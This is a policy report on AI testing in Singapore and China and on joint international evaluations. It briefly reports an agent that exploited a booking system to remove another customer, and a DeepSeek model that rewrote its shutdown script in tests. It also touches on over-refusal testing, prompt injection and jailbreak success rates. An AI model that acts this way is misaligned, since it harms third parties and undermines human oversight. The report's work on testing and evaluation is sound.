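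AI Verify, the Foundation's first toolkit, tests conventional machine-learning models, which predict a number or a category. A bank might use one to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. The toolkit can measure whether the model treats one group worse than another, whether small changes to the input change its prediction, and which inputs matter most. These tests are easy to automate because each prediction is a single value. A chatbot writes free text, so Moonshot sends it questions or attacks and grades the replies.

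AI Verify also includes a checklist, based on 11 governance principles, for reviewing how a company manages its AI. Like NIST's AI RMF, the checklist mostly covers the company's procedures. IMDA later released a separate web application, Process Checks, that applies the 11 principles to products built on language models.

### A Moonshot test from connection to grade

Moonshot became available as an open beta on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot to address LLM safety* (2024). The toolkit does much the same job as the UK's Inspect, but a user can run a standard test by clicking through a web page.

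The small bank with the customer-service assistant would start by connecting it to Moonshot. The AI Verify Foundation supplies connectors for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and these need only an API key, the password for a model provider's service. The bank wants to test its whole assistant, which runs on its own server, so an engineer would have to write a new connector. The Foundation says this takes very little code.

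The bank then picks a set of tests, called a "cookbook". AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* cover hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* demonstrates the one on data disclosure. The user enters a key for the model that will grade the replies, names the run, chooses how many prompts to send and clicks "Run". The grader in this example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the bank should fill its test database with invented customers because the assistant's replies go to OpenAI.

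At the end, the user sees an overall grade from A to E and can download a report or the detailed data behind it. An A for data disclosure shouldn't reassure the bank much. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends no standard benchmark for data leakage, because generic tests don't cover the particular secrets an application can reach. The bank would still have to write its own test of whether Ann can get Bob's balance.

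Moonshot also supports red-teaming, with attacks that staff write by hand or the software generates (AI Verify Foundation, 2024). An employee might ask for Bob's balance directly, then claim to be Bob's wife. If the second attempt works, the software could try many variations on it.

The software was still available and fairly recent in early 2026, though few people seem to follow it. In February the AI Verify Foundation's code repository was at version 0.7.6, with 308 stars and 59 copies made by other programmers to work on. It has attracted more interest than METR's Hawk, but stars don't show that anyone ran a test. The page for the foundation's installable package lists a much older version, 0.4.10, so new users should check which one they are getting. IMDA has also released a leaner edition that developers can build into their own systems and run automatically after each change to a product.

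Moonshot's most distinctive feature may be its local test data. *Open-source Safety Testing Benchmarks and Tools*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), compares free testing tools and notes that Moonshot has datasets for the Singaporean context, including one on colloquial language. In January 2026 IMDA was developing five more benchmarks, on facts, law and undesirable content in Singapore or South-East Asia. Developers elsewhere in the region are unlikely to get such benchmarks from an institute in London.

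### Seventeen deployers and sixteen testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025. IMDA and the Foundation brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application. About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the others came from eight places including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Each application had to be in use or on its way to release, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the model underneath.

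The participants came from ten industries, including banking, insurance, healthcare and software. Standard Chartered had a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, Changi Airport had a chatbot for travellers, and Tookitaki had an assistant for investigating money laundering. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five for customers or citizens. In 12 of the 17, a person reviewed the model's output before it was used.

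The deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by unsafe content and breaches of industry-specific rules. Only five used standard benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. Ten used simulated edge cases, nine used application-specific test data and seven used red-teaming. For example, to test a Malaysian customer-service chatbot, the testing firm AIDX wrote attacks that touched on local religious and racial sensitivities, which a US benchmark would probably miss.

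One participant, MIND Interview, makes a tool for screening job candidates, much like the 15-person company's hiring assistant. Its tester measured bias by sex and race with impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. In the hiring company's name test, the assistant recommended 44% of the copies with women's names and 50% of those with men's, a ratio of 0.88. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The assistant would meet that threshold even though the difference was probably real, so the company should also look at the confidence interval.

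Most pairs used only a few hundred test cases, because they had spent much of their time deciding what to test. If an application fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent tests will include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure occurs in 1% of tests, running 300 tests gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, suggests in the pilot report that about 10,000 prompts will catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. By the same calculation, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

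Many of the pairs needed a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to $7,500–15,000 per application. The testing firm PRISM Eval said the cost and complexity were a particular problem for companies without much expertise or a large security budget.

The AI Verify Foundation's four main recommendations from this work were that developers should choose tests to fit the application, expect to create their own test data, check the steps inside the application as well as its final answer, and use language models as graders only with care. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable data. The Foundation also concluded that human experts are essential at every stage, from choosing which risks to test to interpreting the scores.

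The Foundation's own free tool, Moonshot, seems to have played little part in the pilot, although one aim was to work out how to improve it. Ten of the testers used their own commercial platforms, and the others relied on custom scripts and existing libraries. This is some evidence that these companies needed people who could decide what a good answer looked like, rather than a free tool.

### A hospital checks its report summaries

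Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application to help doctors decide when a patient should have another colonoscopy. It used a version of Anthropic's Claude to extract facts such as the number and size of any polyps from the patient's reports, and to recommend a follow-up under American medical guidelines. SoftServe, a consulting firm, tested the application. The hospital already had an automatic score from a popular open-source tool but wasn't sure the score was reliable enough to replace a doctor's review.

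A general summary score may give every fact equal weight, so a summary that gets nine details right and the number of polyps wrong could score 90% and still lead to bad advice.

SoftServe's method, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes in detail, was to split the answer into parts that ordinary software could check. The hospital provided about 100 anonymised reports, for which experts had already recorded the correct facts and recommendation. SoftServe then designed these tests:

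- whether the application's eight key facts matched the experts' facts
- whether its recommendation matched the experts' recommendation
- whether its facts were consistent with each other, so that a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) didn't also give the size of the largest one
- whether its recommendation followed from its own facts, according to a coded version of the guidelines

A fifth test, which would have checked the experts' own answers for consistency, didn't take place during the pilot.

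The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe published some of what they learned. The application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, which can happen because the guidelines often give the same advice for different findings. For example, a patient with six adenomas should return in three years, and so should a patient with one adenoma of at least 10 millimetres. If the application misread a 12-millimetre adenoma as 8 millimetres, its advice would still be correct for a patient with six adenomas, but the same mistake could delay the next examination by years for a patient with only one.

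SoftServe also found that extracting facts one at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once. It suggested that the application show the source sentence for each fact so that a doctor could check it quickly. It also suggested sending cases to a person when the model's confidence was low.

The exercise took about 30 hours and cost very little in model fees, but the hospital had already done the expensive part by getting busy specialists to label the data. The test used only 100 reports, so even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. SoftServe also warned that so few documents couldn't capture the variety of real reports.

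### The starter kit's five risks

IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into a starter kit of written guidance. It published a draft in 2025 and, after adding bias to the original four risks, released version 1.0 in January 2026. The table applies the kit to the small bank's assistant.

| Risk | What IMDA recommends testing | What the bank might try |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Answers within the application's subject, and its handling of questions outside it | The 200 overdraft questions, plus some about mortgages |
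| Bias in decision making | Outcomes across groups, and the effect of changing one attribute | The same request for help under different names |
| Undesirable content | How easily a user can get harmful or prohibited content | Abusive messages and requests for tax evasion advice |
| Data leakage | How easily a user can get sensitive data | Ann's request for Bob's balance |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attacks in the user's message, or hidden in material the application reads | An instruction planted in a document that a customer uploads |

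A developer first picks the relevant risks and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the application's final output and, if the results are poor, the components inside it, such as a filter or the search of the bank's help pages. Finally, it decides whether the results are good enough for release. IMDA sets no universal pass mark because a medical tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. A developer can therefore choose a lenient pass mark, as NIST also allows.

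The kit also covers applications that refuse too much. An assistant that refused every question could get a perfect score if it were tested only for harmful replies. During the pilot, Changi Airport measured how many of the questions its chatbot refused were ones it should have answered.

The kit is far more specific than the AI RMF, and the bank's engineer could use it without working out which of 72 outcomes apply. It's also written for the period just before release, when a developer can still fix problems fairly easily. At least 60 companies commented on the draft, but they may not have used the kit, and a search found no survey of users.

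In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard would cover benchmarking and red-teaming. If other countries agree to it, developers abroad may follow methods Singapore helped write.

### The sandbox and accredited testers

The pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025. The scheme is called a "sandbox", but it provides no isolated computing environment. A company applies, the AI Verify Foundation introduces it to possible testers, and the company and a tester agree terms. According to the Foundation, they then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication.

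By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). That total appears to include the pilot's 17. The latest 13 included a legal research tool, an accounting application, a chatbot that gives children emotional support and a voice program that medical students use to practise talking to patients. At least three of the original participants found the exercise worth repeating. Changi General Hospital returned with a different application and tester, and the technology company NCS and the chatbot maker Fourtitude also took part again.

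Thirteen applications in about ten months is still very few, and the scheme's design keeps the number small. In its guide for applicants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation asks that each test teach it something new. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude a bank with an ordinary chatbot, though the latest group included several customer-service chatbots. The Foundation provides introductions and guidance for free, but the tester may charge a fee. In 2025 IMDA was planning to pay part of that fee, and tests carried out in Singapore would be more likely to qualify.

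A company that doesn't get into the sandbox can now hire an accredited tester. The Foundation announced an accreditation programme in May 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reported the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot. Such a list is probably more useful than another free tool to a bank manager who can't judge a tester's methods.

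A buyer could easily overlook the accreditation's limits. It lasts one year and covers only certain kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation doesn't certify any AI system as safe, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to the product. If the bank's supplier updates its model a week after the test, the bank has to decide whether to pay for another test.

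### Guidance for AI agents

An agent can do damage while completing its task, and a tester who checks only the final result can miss it. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave the example of an agent that had to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list.

MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, announced the country's first guidance on this, a governance framework, at Davos on 22 January (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework advises companies to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users understand their own responsibilities. If the bank let its assistant make payments, it might set a low limit and require an employee to approve anything above it.

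IMDA updated the framework on 20 May with advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and people's tendency to over-trust automated decisions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the update also added case studies involving companies such as Tencent, Workday and Google. These show that a few large companies have applied parts of the framework, but there is no equivalent evidence for small ones.

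The testing guide for agents followed on 14 October. Developers using it identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. The logs matter most in a case like the gym booking, because they show which tools the agent used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the guide, including Amazon, Google and Singtel. Further changes are likely. A week before the guide came out, a minister told Parliament that the government was reviewing its frameworks for agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

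### Did any company change its product?

The testing probably led some developers to change their applications, but the public evidence doesn't show it. It would be surprising if none of the 30 applications changed. The hospital received specific suggestions that its engineers could have adopted in a few days, but its case study doesn't report that it adopted them. The only change the case study describes is a small one to the application's instructions, which the hospital made so that SoftServe could run the tests.

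The pilot also offered little opportunity to stop a release, because nine of its 17 applications were already in full use and another seven were with a limited group of users. Nobody outside the test had tried the remaining one. A bad result could still have led a company to withdraw a product or delay a wider launch, but companies seldom volunteer for a public exercise with a product they expect to fail.

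Confidentiality makes the programme's effect harder to measure. IMDA and the Foundation didn't ask for the pilot's results, and sandbox participants don't have to share theirs with any regulator. This is a sensible way to attract volunteers, since IMDA regulates some of the companies that might take part, and few would volunteer if a regulator could see their product fail. But without the results, the government can't say how many applications passed.

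The testers also had a commercial interest. The guide for applicants offers testers introductions to potential customers and a chance to demonstrate their methods, and it warns companies that a tester may use the sandbox to win business. A tester who hopes for a contract has a reason to find enough problems to seem useful, but not so many that the client regrets taking part. The same firms supplied much of the evidence for the pilot's conclusion that testing needs experts. But the hospital's experience also supports that conclusion, because its doctors had to define the right answers before anyone could write a test.

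The programme has less to offer developers who make their own models, because it tests applications. This is a reasonable choice. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, points out that a model with excellent benchmark scores may still fail once a company combines it with its own data and filters. But a bank that finds its assistant leaking data can usually only rewrite the instructions, add a filter or switch models, because it can't retrain its supplier's model. Nothing in the sandbox requires anyone to tell the supplier about the fault.

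The Foundation could find out fairly easily whether its tests lead companies to change their products. Its form for companies that have used AI Verify already includes a question about what they did afterwards. The sandbox asks participants to publish their risks, methods, difficulties and hours of work, but not what they changed. A company could say what it changed without revealing its score.

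## How do state standards and testing bodies reach Chinese developers?

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public on the mainland usually has to test it before launch and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies had completed 1,245 of these filings by 31 October 2026, while Singapore's voluntary scheme had tested about 30 applications. The compulsory test mainly covers objectionable content. Other state-backed bodies give advice on dangerous capabilities, but developers don't have to follow it.

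### Filing and registration

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. That phrase is vague enough to cover almost any public chatbot. Inspectors can also make a provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Regulators start with a warning or an order to fix the problem, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

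Developers that build directly on a model someone else has already filed register with the local internet office instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which also gives the filing total, reports 955 registered applications. A Chinese counterpart of the small bank with the customer-service assistant would probably register this way. It would also have to show customers the name of the underlying model and its filing or registration number.

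Both lists are growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, so registrations more than doubled in ten months.

Small firms can get some help with the procedure. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing offers companies one-on-one guidance, which has cut the average filing time to two months. Specialised agencies also sell help with training chatbots to pass the government's content test, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*.

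### The national standard and its 31 risks

The test's details are in GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may normally ignore. But this one exists partly to support filing, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its service approved. A 2024 technical document had already set the criteria for the Article 17 assessment, as SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explained at the time.

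The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A developer has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Share of the 31 | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 26% | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 29% | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 16% | 100 |
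| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 23% | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine and finance | 2 | 6% | 40 |
| Dangerous capabilities or loss of control | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer chooses the subjects of the other 870 questions.

Three of the 31 risks, or about 10%, are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. The share rises to 26% if the whole core-values group counts as political, but the rest of that group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information, which many democracies also restrict in some form.

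The list doesn't cover whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, or whether it would resist being switched off. A few of the listed risks come close, such as promoting terrorism or endangering another person's health. A developer could write questions about poisons under the health risk, but isn't required to.

*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that China's standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also questions how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

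### One filing, from training data to answers

Suppose a 30-person company in Chengdu has trained a small model and wants to launch it as a travel-planning chatbot. The table shows the standard's main checks, with invented results.

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | The company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A travel forum it wants to use as training data | Random, with no set size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | 62 of 1,000 posts (6.2%): fail |
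| Filtered training text, read by staff | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 3,884 (97.1%): pass |
| Filtered training text, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | 98.6%: pass |
| The model's answers, read by staff | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 931 (93.1%): pass |
| The model's answers, checked by software | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 940 (94%): pass |
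| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused | 279 (93%): fail |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused | 9 (3%): pass |

The company can't use the forum, so it drops that source before training. The failed refusal test is harder to fix. The company trains the model to refuse more often, and on the second attempt the model refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions, enough to pass. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 permitted questions (7%) and fails that test, so the company has to adjust the training again.

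The permitted questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a general-purpose chatbot can't pass by declining to discuss politics. It has to answer many of these questions, and its answers should contain none of the 31 risks.

Staff have to read at least 5,600 items for one full attempt: 4,000 pieces of training text, 1,000 answers and 600 possible refusals. At a minute each, that takes about 93 hours. The company must also update its test questions every month and its library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week. This is a lot of work for 30 people, which may explain the demand for tutors.

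The pass mark for answers applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can do terribly on one of them and still pass. If the company writes only the minimum 20 questions on endangering another person's health, a random sample of 1,000 from its 2,000 questions will include about ten of them. Failing all ten would lower the model's score by only one percentage point.

The company also writes its own questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If the same questions appear in the final assessment, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers.

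Once the results are good enough, the company submits its filing through the local internet office. It has to repeat its internal assessment after every important update to the model.

### Weights that go abroad

Publishing a model's weights for people in other countries appears to fall outside the filing system. Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the mainland public and exempts companies and research bodies that develop AI without offering it to that public. The Measures don't mention weights. A Chinese company could therefore, without filing a model, upload it for a developer in Nairobi to download, as long as the company offered no public service in mainland China. The developer wouldn't have to file anything in China either.

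The content rules can still affect the weights. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer can't meet the 90% pass mark just by adding a keyword filter. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers. If it then publishes the same weights, they retain the effects of that training, although anyone who downloads them can try to undo it.

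*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, using accounts set to New York. All three kept to Beijing's official positions on China's political system and territorial claims. The questions were in simplified Chinese and the companies ran the chatbots themselves, so a downloaded copy questioned in English might answer differently.

### Guidance and tests from state bodies

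The standards committee TC260 wrote the filing standard with about 40 organisations, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, so some companies helped write the standard they now have to meet. Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not listed among the organisations.

TC260 also publishes voluntary guidance, including version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025. A summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, highlights lawful handling of training data, protection against data poisoning, and labels that let users recognise synthetic content. The filing standard addresses many of the same issues, so the Chengdu company would already have done much of this work.

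The committee's advice on agents is more practical. It has drafted a guide to using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, from installation to removal. China's national computer emergency team has separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that new national guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

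CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs voluntary tests for companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the announcement that opened registration for its first assessments of 2026. The authorities have also begun building a safety benchmark for AI models that will cover problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

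CAICT also organized a set of safety commitments that several Chinese developers signed in December 2024. Companies renewed them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The article also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the separate commitments AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and that companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. Thirteen Chinese signatories have made a further commitment on agent safety.

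Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done the most work on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory also published the results of its own tests. The framework identifies "red lines", outcomes that a developer must not let its model cause. It has no legal force, but at least one major company now refers to it.

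The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) started in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that little was publicly known about it some months later. Its clearest contribution for developers was to give them a setting for renewing CAICT's commitments. A small company looking for something like Inspect would do better to start with the Shanghai laboratory's free OpenCompass software.

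None of these four bodies decides whether a service may launch. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), many agencies in both China and the United States have a role in frontier AI, and those with authority may lack the skills to test it.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published the most detailed policy of any Chinese open-weight developer. Its 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, none of which is among the 31 risks in the filing standard. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the summary also refers to red lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai laboratory's framework. This is unusually good evidence that voluntary guidance from a state-backed body has influenced a developer, though so far only in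 its written policy.

A model that DeepSeek has approved for its website needs a second approval before the company releases the weights. For each of the four dangers, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
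| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a margin of safety, and the committee's approval |

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and a new model scores 65. The new model is L2 for cyberattacks even if it is mediocre at everything else. This is sensible because someone who wants help with hacking doesn't care about the model's average performance.

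DeepSeek tests every model it plans to release without the filters that run on its own servers. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

DeepSeek assesses a model's capabilities, its tendencies and how well its safeguards work, according to iFeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). A model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so is a different problem from one that is also inclined to deceive. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability.

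The tiers are relative, so when a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, the threshold for L2 rises and DeepSeek can release more capable models under the standard procedure. This is defensible, because a slightly weaker model adds little danger if anyone can already download a stronger one. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release relaxes the requirements for all of them.

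Outsiders will also have trouble checking DeepSeek's decisions. The policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek promises to state in each model card which risks it evaluated and why it released the model, but it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management, safety, law and product, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's next major open-weight release will be the first chance to see whether it does.

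### What other developers publish

Most Chinese developers publish very little about safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. It found published safety results for 31 models, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by the day of their launch. For 813, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure.

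These figures count only published test results, and companies may have tested many more models privately. A company that put one of these models into a filed public service would have had to run the content tests. The total also goes back to 2021, before most companies anywhere reported such results. But people who download a model can't use an unpublished test report, and even the careful companies usually didn't publish one at launch.

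There is little evidence on individual companies other than DeepSeek. Moonshot promised in July 2026 to release the weights of Kimi K3. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as able to compete with leading American models. A search found no policy like DeepSeek's from Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba, and ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's as the first in China designed for open-weight releases. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, so it was among the companies that AI Frontiers found had not fulfilled them.

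The filing and registration lists are the best available evidence on smaller firms. They show that hundreds of companies have gone through the official procedure, but they omit test scores and services that failed.

Independent tests suggest that voluntary effort has been uneven. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for government because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. In May 2026 *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework, so it has an interest in publicizing these risks, but the think tank's coding-model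 tests suggest a similar gap between capability and safeguards.

### Reach and content control

The case for the Chinese system is that it reaches companies that would never look for a testing tool. The Chengdu company can't legally launch without testing, whether or not it thinks testing is worthwhile. It ends up with a bank of test questions, staff who have read thousands of answers, and a habit of retesting after updates. The agencies that train chatbots for the test also suggest that the requirement changes products before release, which is much harder to show for Inspect or the AI RMF.

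Much of the test is also useful outside politics. Discrimination is the largest group of risks, and the standard also covers privacy, stolen trade secrets and bad medical information. It covers each of these less thoroughly than a purpose-built test would. For example, the standard checks whether a hiring assistant writes something discriminatory, but doesn't require the company to compare the assistant's recommendations for men and women.

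Critics reply that a compulsory test directs effort towards whatever it measures. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and regulators remain focused on content. A lab that does so has little reason to pay for biological or loss-of-control tests that no regulator requires. Several people Asia Society spoke to also said that American limits on computing power left labs with fewer resources for testing.

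Chinese enforcement also comes in campaigns and is "selective and uneven", according to a 2025 Concordia AI report quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*. One such campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of filed and registered services, so many companies may be operating without filing or registering, although some of the products may have broken other rules.

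The critics are right about what the test covers today, but regulators could add other tests to the same system. They could make help with cyberattacks a 32nd risk, with its own pass mark, and every new filing would then have to include it. Loss of control would be harder to add, because a list of questions can't show whether an agent would rewrite its shutdown script. To test that, developers would need sandboxes and people who know how to run them. Neither change would cover weights that a company publishes only for users abroad, unless the government also extended the rules beyond services for the mainland public. It may soon have a chance to do so, since China's main planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on an AI law.

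## Do joint tests between governments build testing skill?

Joint tests have given newer government institutes useful practice, but there is little public evidence that developers have benefited. The tests come from an international network of AI institutes with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China isn't a member. The results show how badly an automatic grader can misjudge answers in languages other than English, so they matter most to developers whose customers write in those languages.

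### From safety to measurement

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator, according to DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. Members now concentrate on how to test AI well, which the UK presents as a way to build trust and encourage adoption. NIST describes American aims in more political terms, including reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

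The joint exercises had always been mainly about method, so the new name probably changed little for them.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one test, English in the others | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual safeguards, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia |
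| Agents: fraud and data leaks, mid-2025 | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea |
| Agents: hacking, mid-2025 | Two unnamed open models | English | UK, EU and Australia |

The US helped lead the pilot. It isn't listed among the participants in the later exercises, although the hacking tests used code from CAISI. A search found no exercise for the whole network after July 2025, but pairs of members have continued to work together, as the UK and US did on Kimi K3.

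### One model, three scores

In the pilot, testers from three countries gave the same model the same school maths problems and got different results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% in the US, 94.8% in the UK and 89.9% in Singapore. The teams then shared their code and read the logs together. Their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's reply and in how long a reply it allowed. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

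A developer working alone has nobody to compare logs with, so it might spend weeks retraining a model that scored poorly only because the test cut off its answers.

Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 in the UK to 82.7 in the US, with Singapore at 77.5. The American testers had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, so this time the gap didn't come from a mistake. A company could honestly advertise the higher figure, but a customer who writes short, plain prompts might get results closer to the lower one.

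### Ten languages

The multilingual exercise tested whether safeguards, such as trained refusals, still work when the user doesn't write in English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran them through its Moonshot software, and each institute graded the answers in one to three languages.

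*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, staying within roughly 10–15% of it.

Some individual gaps were much larger. In Japan's analysis, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Korea's institute looked at 127 cases in which an attack worked in only one of its two languages, and in 98 of them that language was Korean. But English wasn't always safer. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

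Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, "to copy", which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt, about copying work by T. S. Eliot, didn't test misuse for Canadian users because the copyright has expired in Canada.

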